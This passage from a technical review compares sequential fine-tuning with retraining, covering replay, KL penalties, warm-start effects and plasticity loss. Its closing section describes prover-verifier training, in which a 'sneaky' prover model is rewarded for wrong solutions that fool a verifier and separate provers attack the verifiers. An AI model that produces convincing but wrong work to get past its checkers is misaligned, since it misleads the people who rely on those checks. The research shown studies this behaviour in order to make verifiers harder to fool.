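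which grows with the square of T, as retraining does. With c = 1/3, ten rounds cost 25N. With c = 1 they cost 55N, because every round then trains on all the data.

These totals count every round from the start. A developer who already has the model from round nine needs to compare only the training required for the next update, which is 2N for sequential fine-tuning at ρ = 1 and 10N for retraining. Verwimp and colleagues also leave earlier training out of the comparison.

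### Classifiers that need regular updates

Sanders and Harang (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in the Context of Model Updates*, compared sequential fine-tuning with retraining from initialisation on a malware detector, a network with five large layers, not a language model. They trained a base model on five months of files, about four million a month, and then updated it on each of four more months in turn. They trained another network from random weights on all nine months at once. The main score measured how well a model ranked malicious files above harmless ones, averaged over those nine months and three later ones.

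An L2 penalty on weight changes reduced both forgetting and learning, and the updated network did not match the retrained one at any penalty strength. Elastic weight consolidation did slightly better. Replay worked best, especially when the old data was added to the new data instead of displacing it. The updated network very nearly matched the retrained one when elastic weight consolidation was combined with replay of one old file for every new one (ρ = 1).

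Each update took about twice as long as plain fine-tuning but still used much less compute than retraining. The four updates together processed 32 million files per pass over the data, whereas retraining every month would have processed 24 + 28 + 32 + 36 = 120 million.

In *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications*, Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested RoBERTa, an early pretrained language model, on labelling legal documents. They trained the first version on documents from before 2019, then simulated two years of use. Retraining meant starting again from the pretrained RoBERTa, not from random weights.

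| Update method | Updates | Average score | Retraining time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data, whenever the score has dropped | 11 | 76.6 | 258 |
| Retrain from RoBERTa on all data, every six months | 3 | 74.6 | 3,795 |
| Continue on new data, every six months | 3 | 74.4 | 106 |
| Continue on new and some old data, every six months | 3 | 72.4 | 291 |
| Continue on all data, every six months | 3 | 69.7 | 1,665 |

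On the same six-month schedule, continuing training on new data alone matched retraining in about one thirty-sixth of the time. Updating more often, which is practical because each update is quick, gave a 2-point lead over retraining every six months. But the researchers did not try retraining on the more frequent schedule, so the lead may come from the schedule rather than the method.

The score covers only documents from the two simulated years, when the data was changing quickly. It measures how well a model kept up with the changes, not how much it retained, which explains why adding old data lowered it. This is good evidence for plain sequential fine-tuning when a model will only handle recent inputs, but it doesn't show that the model could still label older documents.

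The starting weights also made a difference. Continuing on all the data scored 4.9 points lower than retraining on it. In a second set of runs, where the held-out test set was the newest documents instead of a balanced sample, both methods scored about 57, while continuing on new data alone scored 70.4.

### When no old data is missing

Verwimp and colleagues kept all the earlier training data, so missing data was not a problem. They trained an image classifier on 70 categories, then continued training it on those 70 plus 30 new ones. The network they retrained for comparison started from random weights, so the results may not carry over to language models, which restart from pretrained weights.

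Simply continuing gave an accuracy of 65.3%, slightly below the 65.9% from retraining, and was no faster. The researchers then made four changes to continued training:

1. They shrank the old weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise.
2. They penalised distance from the original random weights.
3. They replayed the easiest and hardest old examples less often.
4. They lowered the learning rate more quickly.

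With all four and a schedule half as long, the continued network reached 68.8%. A network retrained with the same penalty reached 67.9%, and the continued network passed that score 2.6 times as fast.

The first two changes pull the weights towards a fresh initialisation, whereas a KL penalty keeps the model close to its previous version. This suggests that when all the old data is available, loss of plasticity replaces forgetting as the main obstacle.

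The advantage was larger when the new categories made up a smaller share of the total. It also kept growing over ten further rounds of five categories each. By then the continued network had trained for more steps in total than any single retrained one, which helps explain why it scored higher.

### Language models taught unrelated skills

*Soup to Go* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three language models on mathematics and then on law. For comparison, it trained the same pretrained models on both datasets at once, which amounts to retraining from initialisation. It tested ordinary replay and its own method, *sequential fine-tuning with averaging* (SFA), which needs no old data. At regular intervals during the second round, SFA averages the model's current weights equally with those from the end of the first round, then continues training from the result.

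Averaging acts much like a penalty on changed weights. Let θ be the current weights, θ₀ the old ones, g the gradient of the new loss and η the learning rate. One training step with an L2 penalty of strength λ gives

θ − η[g + λ(θ − θ₀)] = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ₀ − ηg,

which is a weighted average of the current and old weights, minus the usual step. SFA averages only a few times per round, so the program doesn't have to keep the old weights in memory at every step.

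Each cell in the table gives the percentage score on school mathematics, followed by the average score on three legal tests. SFA averaged the weights four times during the law round.

| Model | Trained on both at once | Sequential, no safeguard | Sequential, 10% replay | Sequential, SFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 40; 74 | 0; 77 | 33; 73 | 31; 68 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54; 70 | 0; 81 | 49; 52 | 46; 54 |
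| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 59; 90 | 0; 88 | 51; 89 | 35; 87 |

With plain fine-tuning, all three models lost their mathematical ability completely. Replaying 10% (ρ = 0.11) restored most of it but left the models 5 to 8 points behind the jointly trained ones. For Qwen, cutting replay to 5% widened the gap from 8 points to 18. All three models retained less mathematical ability with SFA than with replay, but far more than with plain fine-tuning.

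On law, Pythia and Qwen with replay came within a point of joint training, while Llama was 18 points behind. But Llama's legal scores are erratic. In the terms-of-service test, one of three, it scored 86% after plain sequential fine-tuning and 27% after joint training.

Joint training did not always score highest. When Llama was trained on code first and then mathematics, averaging the weights once at the end gave 18% on code and 49% on mathematics, compared with 9% and 40% for joint training. But the original Llama had scored 15% on code, and a version trained only on code scored 35%. Since joint training made the model worse at code, it probably used poor settings, so this comparison may reflect unequal tuning.

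### Five rounds of distillation

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* describes a longer test. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn, each from an expert model for that domain. The model wrote its own answers, and the expert supplied target probabilities for their tokens. To replay an earlier domain, the model answered old prompts, and a frozen copy of it from the end of the previous round supplied the targets. The method combines replay with a KL penalty on old prompts.

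The joint baseline started from the same model and learned all five domains together, with every expert available. After the fifth round, plain sequential training was 6.2 points behind it on the average of 14 benchmarks. How much of this gap replay closed depended on how the researchers divided the replay among earlier domains:

- With one replay step for every three new steps, shared among all the earlier domains, the remaining gap was 2.4 points. Under this schedule, the model replayed safety for only a single step in the whole sequence.
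- With seven replay steps for every earlier domain in every round, the gap was 0.4 points, which is within the noise.

The second schedule took 174 steps in total, compared with 208 for the joint run. If a developer needed a model after every round, retraining each time with a single pass over the prompts would take 20 + 41 + 62 + 83 + 104 = 310 steps. However, the second schedule's replay steps grow with the square of the number of rounds, and the model scored lower on the newest domain than it did with shared replay.

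Another option is to let the model forget and repair it at the end. A developer who has saved the model after every round can use each saved copy to teach the final model that round's domain again. A final stage of this kind closed 5.9 points of the 6.2-point gap in 35 steps. However, this requires storing all the saved models, and the models released before the repair still have the losses.

Here too, another method outscored joint training. When all five experts were available, TIES, which merges the weights of separately trained experts without further training, scored more than 3 points above every trained model. The experts had all started from the same model and their weights had changed very little, which is the best case for merging.

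The paper also cites a study in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.8 when trained on its domains one after another, compared with 64.4 for joint training. The sequential score comes from the best of several task orders, so choosing the best order probably explains some of the lead.

### How large is the remaining gap?

The table compares these results with an earlier one, the self-synthesized rehearsal experiment of Huang, Cui and colleagues. For the models trained on mathematics and law, the table weights the two subjects equally. The studies use different scales, so the last column is the best for comparing them.

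| Model and tasks | Rounds | Safeguard | Gap without it | Gap with it | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, mathematics then law | 2 | 10% replay | 18.5 | 3.8 | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics then law | 2 | 10% replay | 21.5 | 11.7 | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics then law | 2 | 10% replay | 30.3 | 4.3 | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B, five language tasks | 5 | 10% replay | 34.1 | 2.8 | 92% |
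| Llama 2 7B, five language tasks | 5 | Synthetic replay | 34.1 | 0.9 | 97% |
| 1.5B reasoning model, five domains | 5 | Shared replay with KL | 6.2 | 2.4 | 61% |
| 1.5B reasoning model, five domains | 5 | Fixed replay per domain with KL | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% |

Replay usually closes most of the gap, but a few points often remain. In both cases where less than a point remained, the replayed prompts were paired with answers or probabilities from an earlier version of the model instead of the original answers. That fits the earlier findings on fresh answers to stored prompts, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

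*LLaVA-c* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that answers questions about images. Its sequential training method matched joint training on the new tasks and took much less time. The joint run also needed the original training data.

### Earlier rounds can help or hurt the new task

Even a developer who doesn't mind forgetting may do better to restart from the pretrained weights. In *Towards Robust and Efficient Continual Language Learning*, Fisch, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a small T5 model on one task and then another, for 1,757 pairs drawn from 55 tasks. They compared how quickly this model and one starting from the pretrained weights learned the second task.

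The first task made little difference in many pairs, but clearly helped or hurt in others. Of the models that first learned to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings, 73% did more than 5% better on the second task, while 70% of those first trained on mathematics problems did more than 5% worse. The researchers had searched for pairs with strong effects, so such effects are probably less common in practice.

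Their solution is to save the model after every round and use a small classifier to choose the starting point for the next one. The pretrained model is always among the options. With this method, a developer doesn't have to choose one approach for the whole sequence of rounds.

### Continued pretraining

Developers face the same choice on a larger scale when they update a pretrained model with hundreds of billions of new tokens. Here, retraining means starting again from random weights.

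Ibrahim and colleagues pretrained models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of mostly English text. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of newer English text or 200 billion tokens of German. They trained the baseline from random weights on the old and new data together. For English, the update takes 300 billion tokens and retraining takes 600 billion.

The learning rate had to be chosen as carefully as the replay. Pretraining normally ends at a low rate, and models that continued at that rate forgot the least but did not learn the new data well. The researchers therefore raised the rate back to its original peak (*re-warming*) and lowered it again over the round. The models then learned more but also forgot more, and replay reduced the forgetting.

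| Model and new data | Training | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405M parameters, English | Continued, no replay | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| | Retrained | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| 10B parameters, English | Continued, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| | Continued, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| | Retrained | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
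| 405M parameters, German | Continued, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| | Continued, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| | Retrained | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

With replay, the continued and retrained models have equal or nearly equal average losses, but the continued model is slightly worse on the old data in all three cases and slightly better on the new. More replay removed this difference. At 50% replay (ρ = 1), the small English model's losses were within 0.01 of the retrained model's on both datasets, although it had trained on 150 billion fewer new tokens. The German model with 50% replay had lower losses than the retrained one on both datasets.

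This success depended on each round containing a broad mixture of text. When the researchers split the newer English text by source and trained on one source after another, the results were poor, and they advise against updating a general-purpose model that way.

Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, recommend instead starting from the final pretraining learning rate and reducing it further. They continued training a 15-billion-parameter Nvidia model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and every form of re-warming they tried lowered accuracy. Their advice probably differs because most of their data came from the original pretraining sources, so the model had less to adapt to than one that switches to German.

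Despite its title, *Reuse, Don't Retrain* does not compare continued training with retraining from initialisation. Its best recipe raised average accuracy from 48.9% to 56.1% with 300 billion more tokens, compared with 51.5% for a baseline that continued training on the original data mixture. Retraining on all the data would have taken about 8.3 trillion tokens, nearly 28 times as many as the recipe used, so the omission is understandable.

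More recent work confirms that replay helps at this scale. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model's loss, averaged over all its tasks, was 1.47 without replay, 1.08 with 25% replay and 0.97 with 50%. A 560-million-parameter model with 25% replay also reached a lower loss (2.40) than a 1-billion-parameter model without replay (2.50).

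*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses 20% replay (ρ = 0.25) in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After 65 billion tokens, scores on every group of general benchmarks were within 1.2 points of where they started, and 40% replay brought no clear benefit. Too high a learning rate damaged general abilities even with replay. The paper compares the model with its starting checkpoint, so the results show that it retained its abilities but not that it matches a retrained model.

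### Conditions for a match

The comparisons support replacing retraining with sequential fine-tuning in two situations. The first is when the model only has to handle recent inputs. Plain fine-tuning on new data can then be enough, as it was for the legal documents.

The second is a model that must keep its old abilities, if the developer can meet several conditions:

- The replay covers every earlier round, and its amount per round does not shrink as rounds accumulate.
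- Each round contains a broad mixture of data, or the tasks have enough in common.
- The developer tunes the learning rate for the new round instead of keeping the final rate from the last one.
- There are only a few rounds.

If the tasks are narrow and unrelated, and replay makes up only 5% or 10% of the data, the model will probably score several points lower on the older task.

The largest gap in the evidence is on long sequences of fine-tuning rounds. None of the language-model comparisons with a joint baseline in the table above goes beyond five rounds, and the distillation paper cites an earlier finding that replay falls behind joint training when there are many tasks. Evidence is also missing for larger models, as the largest compared with a retrained counterpart had 7 billion parameters for fine-tuning and 10 billion for pretraining.

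None of these studies compares retraining from initialisation to sequential fine-tuning with a KL penalty on new prompts alone, the form that RL most often uses. For successive rounds of RL, the distillation paper cites a study in which joint distillation scored 0.937 and sequential RL scored 0.775, on a scale where 1 matches the performance of each domain's own expert. But that study changed both the training method and the order of training, so the difference can't be attributed to either alone.

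A developer can fill some of these gaps for their own model by occasionally retraining from initialisation as a check. After ten rounds with ρ = 0.05, one full retraining raises the total training from 10.5N to 20.5N, well under half of the 55N needed to retrain every round. If the retrained model is clearly better, the developer can release it and start the next round from there.

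## Why can the two routes end in different models even with the same data?

If a developer replays all the earlier data in every round, the sequential model trains on the same data as a retrained one. In a linear model with enough weights to fit everything, both routes end at the same weights. This is because gradient descent goes to the solution nearest to its starting weights, and adding data only narrows the set of solutions. Similarly, if a line is drawn on a wall, going to the nearest point on the wall and from there to the nearest point on the line leads to the same place as going straight to the nearest point on the line.

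There is no such guarantee for deep networks, because their loss has many separate low regions and the first round of fine-tuning can determine which one the model ends up in.

### When the model is nearly full

A network can store only a limited amount of information. *Forgetting in Language Models*, by Marek and colleagues, cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for current designs. The most compute-efficient pretraining uses 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model has 0.1 to 0.2 bits of storage for each training token. At 17,000 tokens per parameter, it has about a thousandth of that. Text is repetitive, so a model doesn't need to store every token, but the heavily trained model has much less room for anything new.

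Marek and colleagues give this explanation for the English–Spanish experiment described earlier, in which the model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by losing English, while the model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish and kept its English.

Retraining does not remove this limit. When the researchers trained a small model to convergence on English and Spanish together, no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. The proportion of Spanish in the data determined which language the model learned better. In sequential training, the weight of the KL penalty has a similar effect. The two routes can therefore give different scores simply because they divide the same capacity differently. A developer can check for this by varying the replay weight. If some value gives the sequential model the same scores as the retrained one, the two models differed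 only in how they balanced the old and new data. If both models fall short on the combined data at every balance, a larger model may be the only remedy.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it. They also found that capacity mattered less than replay. When they fine-tuned models of many sizes on mathematics, a KL penalty on pretraining text reduced forgetting far more than making the model larger did.

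### The warm-start gap

Starting a network from the weights of an earlier run is called *warm-starting*. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, showed that it can make an image classifier worse even when no data is missing. They trained some networks to convergence on a random half of a dataset, then trained them on the whole dataset. They trained others on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives accuracy on unseen images.

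| Model and dataset | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The second stage included all the old images, and both halves came from the same collection, so neither forgetting nor a change of task can explain the gap. The warm-started ResNets also fitted their training data as well as the others and were worse only on unseen images. Logistic regression, whose loss has a single low region, did almost as well when warm-started.

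Even a few passes over the first half caused damage. Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones. But these took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had gained nothing from the first stage.

The likely cause is the gradient imbalance that also produces the stability gap. The old images have almost no loss at the start, so the first updates come mostly from the new ones.

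Ash and Adams's remedy, *shrink and perturb*, changes the weights before each new round:

starting weight = s × previous weight + small random noise,

where s is between 0 and 1. In a simple network with L layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the final scores by sᴸ. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the network becomes less confident. Suppose a three-layer network scores the right one of two answers 4 points above the wrong one, which gives it a probability of 0.98. With s = 0.6, the lead shrinks to 0.86 and the probability to 0.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to that lead becomes about 16 times larger, so the old example again has a real influence on training.

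When new images arrived 1,000 at a time, s = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from random weights each time, and training was much faster. Some smaller values of s gave better accuracy.

Verwimp and colleagues used shrink and perturb as one of their four changes to continued training. On its own, it raised the continued network's accuracy to 66.4%, just above the retrained network's. The warm-start gap also varied between datasets, with plain continued training about 2 points behind retraining on CIFAR-10 but slightly ahead on a set of product photographs.

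### Does the gap appear in language models?

Retraining a fine-tuned language model normally starts again from the pretrained weights, so both routes have a warm start. Ash and Adams found that pretraining on a different dataset often helped when the new dataset was small, but could hurt when it was large. Fine-tuning datasets are usually tiny compared with pretraining data, which favours keeping the pretrained weights. But this doesn't settle whether the weights from an earlier fine-tuning round are a worse starting point than the pretrained ones.

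Han, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a pretrained language model in *FIRE*. They pretrained a model with about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then trained it on a mixture of that text and a larger web corpus. They began the second stage from the best checkpoint of the first, or from checkpoints saved after 30,000 and 60,000 steps. The longer the first stage had continued past its best point, the worse the final model was, but restarting from random weights was worse still. Shrink and perturb, a partial reset, worked better than either plain continued training or a full reset.

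FIRE itself, the paper's own method, did best. Before the second stage, it replaces each weight matrix W with

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2),

the nearest matrix whose columns all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. This keeps the weights close to their old values while removing the distortions that make further learning hard. It adds less than 1% to training time. Han and colleagues did not test it on successive rounds of fine-tuning.

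Two other results suggest that starting from existing weights often helps. *CoPeP* (2026) trained protein language models on successive years of data and found that continual training generally gave better models than training on all the data together. Every safeguard tested, including shrink and perturb, beat plain continued training. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) used the weights of a small language model to start a larger one. This sped up training most reliably when the larger model was twice the size, but the benefit shrank as the training budget grew.

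So the effect carries over only partly to language models. Training too long on early data can harm their later learning, but in these tests discarding the old weights was not better than keeping them.

For fine-tuning, shrinking all the weights towards zero would also weaken what the model learned in pretraining. A more natural version would shrink only the changes since the initialisation:

starting weight = initialisation + s × (previous weight − initialisation).

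With LoRA, this means multiplying the learned correction by s. Setting s = 1 gives sequential fine-tuning, and s = 0 gives retraining from initialisation, so a developer with all the old data could try values in between. None of these studies tested this version.

### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

The warm-start gap can appear after a single earlier round. A network can also become gradually worse at learning over a long series of tasks. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this on a sequence of thousands of image-recognition tasks in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of their 2024 article in *Nature*. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, repeatedly resets a few of the network's least useful units to random weights during training.

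Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same effect in language models. They trained models with 5 to 314 million non-embedding parameters on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, and repeated the sequence up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy.

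At first, most of the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, because the other languages had taught them something useful. Later they all became slower. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in an 83-million-parameter one. The researchers fitted this relation to the point where it began:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.827,

where T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks and P is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, it gives about 9 trillion.

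These figures go far beyond the sizes tested, but they fit earlier evidence. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Springer and colleagues reported in 2025 that 1-billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than about 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but that 7-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens showed no consistent sign of this.

Plasticity also declined when small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of task are not the only cause. But the decline came later. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed training before a 27-million-parameter model became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the start, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn. The researchers also looked for a cause inside the networks. Weights grew, some units became almost inactive, and some attention heads spread their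 attention almost evenly over the text or concentrated it on very few tokens, but none of these changes matched the decline in every model.

Only plasticity lost *after* the initialisation matters for the choice between the two routes. If long pretraining has made a model harder to fine-tune, retraining has the same problem because it starts from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning rounds are also short by comparison. At 100 million tokens per round, reaching 1.8 trillion tokens would take 18,000 rounds. On this evidence, a developer with five or ten rounds has little reason to expect much loss of plasticity. But fine-tuning data is narrower than web text and developers often repeat it, so counting tokens may underestimate the risk.

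Full replay could make new tasks harder to learn much sooner. In *Forget Forgetting*, Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025) taught an image classifier 100 categories in ten rounds. As they enlarged the store of old examples, the classifier forgot less but generally became less accurate on each new task. They suggest that with a large store, each round's training data looks much like the last round's, so the model tends to reuse what it has already learned. With full replay, only a tenth of the data in the last of ten equal rounds is new.

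A retrained model also sees this mixture, so the small share of new data cannot by itself explain why the two routes end in different models. Resetting the weights before each round, while keeping all the data, let the network reach a lower training loss, which is better evidence that the old weights were the cause.

Cho and colleagues propose a partial reset. Early in each round, their method finds the parameters that contribute least to learning the new task and moves them back towards their pretrained values. It also keeps a running average of the weights. They report that this beat strong baselines on TRACE, the eight-task sequence for language models, with about as much training compute as ordinary replay. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that eight tasks may be too few for plasticity loss to show reliably, so the gain on TRACE doesn't prove that the method fixed it.

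### Skills that break in the next round

An earlier round can also leave a weakness that no test at the end of that round detects. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, September 2026) found one such case. Some developers teach a model to reason by training it many times on the same few hundred worked solutions, and Sheikh tested whether the reasoning survives an unrelated round of fine-tuning.

He started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained three LoRA adapters on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. Each adapter received 140 updates of 32 examples:

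- The *drilled* model saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The *once-trained* model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The *fresh-solution* model saw the drilled model's problems equally often, but with a new solution almost every time.

Each adapter then went through a stage that taught no mathematics. The mildest was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. Two harsher stages used 20 updates at three times that rate, either on instructions or on puzzles paired with only their answers. The table gives accuracy on 221 competition problems. In each test, the program opened the model's reasoning section, so the scores don't just measure whether the model started reasoning on its own.

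| Model | Before the later stage | Instructions, one pass | Instructions, triple rate | Bare answers, triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution model was trained on as few problems as the drilled one and lost nothing, so the damage came from repeating the same texts. The effect recurred in new runs and in two other models, although its size varied widely. At the triple rate, the drilled model lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more on instructions than the once-trained one, depending on which of four sets of solutions was drilled.

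The later training had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it. Five updates on 160 new mathematics solutions raised the drilled model from 59.3% back to 93.9%. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked equally well.

Why repetition has this effect is still unclear. Repetition made the drilled model overconfident in its most likely tokens, and the model's forward KL divergence from the base model reached 0.111 nats per token. But Sheikh made another model almost as overconfident without repeating any text. That model had a divergence of 0.082 and kept the skill through both harsh stages, so a large divergence doesn't always make a skill fragile.

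Sheikh tested replay in only one setting, a stage of 60 updates on instructions at the original learning rate, and there it prevented most of the damage. Without replay, the drilled model lost 13.1 points more than the once-trained model. When two of every 32 examples came from the original solutions (ρ = 0.07), the difference was only 1.1 points.

The result was different for a skill the base model lacked, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. Here repetition mainly hindered learning. The drilled model reached 37.9%, compared with 66.3% for the once-trained model. In the 60-update stage, the drilled model then lost about 11 points and the once-trained model about 16, so the drilled model was no more fragile in absolute terms. The harsher instruction stage reduced both models' scores almost to zero.

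These results are relevant to full replay because it also repeats old examples. If each of ten rounds makes one pass over all the data so far, a sequential model trains on every first-round example ten times, while a model retrained once at the end trains on it once. In Sheikh's main experiment, damage appeared between 3.3 and 7.7 passes. Replay spreads the repetitions among other data, which may make them less harmful, and continued replay should protect the skill. The risk is greatest when somebody later fine-tunes the model without replay. Replacing stored answers with fresh correct ones, as On-Policy Replay does, would avoid most of the exact repetition. All of Sheikh's experiments used LoRA, so full fine-tuning may behave differently.

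### How a KL penalty preserves old mistakes

A KL penalty can also separate the two routes by design, because it preserves the reference model's wrong predictions along with its right ones.

Suppose the initialisation gives the right and wrong answers to a question equal probability. A labelling error in round one then lowers the right answer's probability to 0.1. The developer corrects the error in the stored data and runs a second round of RL, with a reward of 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one and β = 1. By the earlier formula, the odds of the right answer under the best policy are e times its odds under the reference.

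| Route | Reference model | Best probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Model from round one | 0.23 |
| Retrained on corrected data | Initialisation | 0.73 |

More training would not close this gap, because each value is already the optimum for its objective. The sequential model could match the retrained one only if the developer lowered β to about 0.31, which would also weaken the protection for everything else.

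Supervised training has the same problem. If the new data gives the right answer and a forward KL penalty applies equally often to the same question, the best probability of the right answer is

(1 + βq) / (1 + β),

where q is its probability under the reference. With q = 0.1, this is 0.92 for β = 0.1 and 0.55 for β = 1.

The penalty can also block corrections that nobody made explicitly. The model may learn a general rule from new data that would fix its mistakes on older questions. Retraining on the pooled data allows this improvement, but a penalty on the older questions discourages it.

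None of the experiments described so far counted how many old mistakes a KL penalty preserves. The closest evidence is the test by Kaczér and colleagues in which arithmetic symbols changed their meaning and the penalty blocked nearly all of the new learning. The old answers had been correct under the old meanings, but the penalty works the same way on outdated and mistaken answers.

If the developer has an answer key or an automatic check, the simplest remedy is to apply the KL penalty only to old prompts that the earlier model answered correctly and to replay the correct answers for the rest. Otherwise, the developer can use the initialisation as the reference for the penalty, which avoids preserving mistakes from later rounds, and rely on replay to protect what those rounds taught.

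## What do training loops that generate their own data do between rounds?

In most of the experiments so far, each round's new data did not depend on what the model had already learned. In some training loops, however, the current model writes part of the next round's data or determines which examples a teacher writes. One round can then affect the next through both the weights and the data. Restarting from the initialisation blocks only the effect through the weights.

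In STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022), for example, a model writes a worked solution to every problem in a set, and the developer fine-tunes on the solutions that reach the right answer. The improved model then writes the next round's solutions. Each round of fine-tuning restarts from the original pretrained model to avoid overfitting, but progress still carries over because a better model has written the data.

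Losses carry over in the same way. Suppose the first model solves 40 out of 100 problems, and the second solves 55 but fails on 5 of the original 40. The next dataset contains no solutions to those 5 problems, and a restart does not restore them. To restore them, the developer needs the stored solutions from the first round.

### Prover-verifier training

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that restarts its models every round and keeps old data. The loop was meant to train a model whose solutions to school mathematics problems people can easily check. RL that rewarded only correct answers made the model accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became unintelligible.

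Their loop trains two models. The *verifier* is a small model that scores how convincing a solution is. The *prover* is a larger model that plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, for wrong solutions that do. The two models train on separate halves of the problems. Each round has five steps:

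1. Load the verifier's initial weights.
2. Train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and wrong ones from each.
3. Load the prover's initial weights.
4. Train the prover by RL against the new verifier, with a small KL penalty towards the prover's initialisation.
5. Sample solutions from the new prover for the next round's mixture.

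Only the verifier's data mixture changes between rounds. Replay in sequential fine-tuning protects what the weights have already learned, but here no weights carry over, so the stored solutions are the only record of earlier rounds. A verifier trained only on the latest prover's solutions would have no examples of earlier provers' tricks, so the next sneaky prover could use them again.

The verifier trains on the same number of solutions per problem in every round, so each earlier prover's share shrinks over time, as it does with a fixed replay ratio. If the developer retrained on everything, the verifier's training would grow each round.

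Restarting the prover stops it from carrying over strategies that worked only on a weaker verifier. It also makes the rounds comparable, because every sneaky prover starts from the same weights. The number of RL steps a sneaky prover needs to fool the verifier therefore measures the verifier's strength, and this number rose over the rounds.

The two roles share weights, which might have slowed the sneaky prover, so Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate provers purely to attack the verifiers. No attack on verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. Verifiers a tenth of that size remained exploitable until round 4.

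The KL penalty keeps the prover near a model fine-tuned on human-written mathematics. The penalty alone did not keep solutions readable, since the run that rewarded only correctness used it too and its solutions became harder to read. Most of the gain in legibility therefore probably came from the verifier. By the end of training, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the initial model, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution could judge both models' work equally accurately. The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

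A verifier trained on old data can also learn to recognise writing styles instead of finding mistakes, because most correct solutions come from the helpful role and most wrong ones from the sneaky role. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly, but in the last round it did little better than chance. When the reward instead put correctness ahead of being convincing, the styles stayed distinct and the verifier did not become consistently harder to fool.

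The researchers mainly tuned the share of samples from each earlier round. They used the default learning rate and KL coefficient from ChatGPT's post-training. They chose the shares at one verifier size by checking whether robustness rose over the rounds, so the rise at that size partly reflects that selection. The rise at other sizes, where they reused the same shares, is better evidence.

The paper shows that restarting works, but does not compare it with continuing from the previous round's weights. A verifier that kept its weights might need fewer old solutions. A prover that kept its weights would already be able to fool the last verifier, which could help it find new flaws or keep it using an old style.

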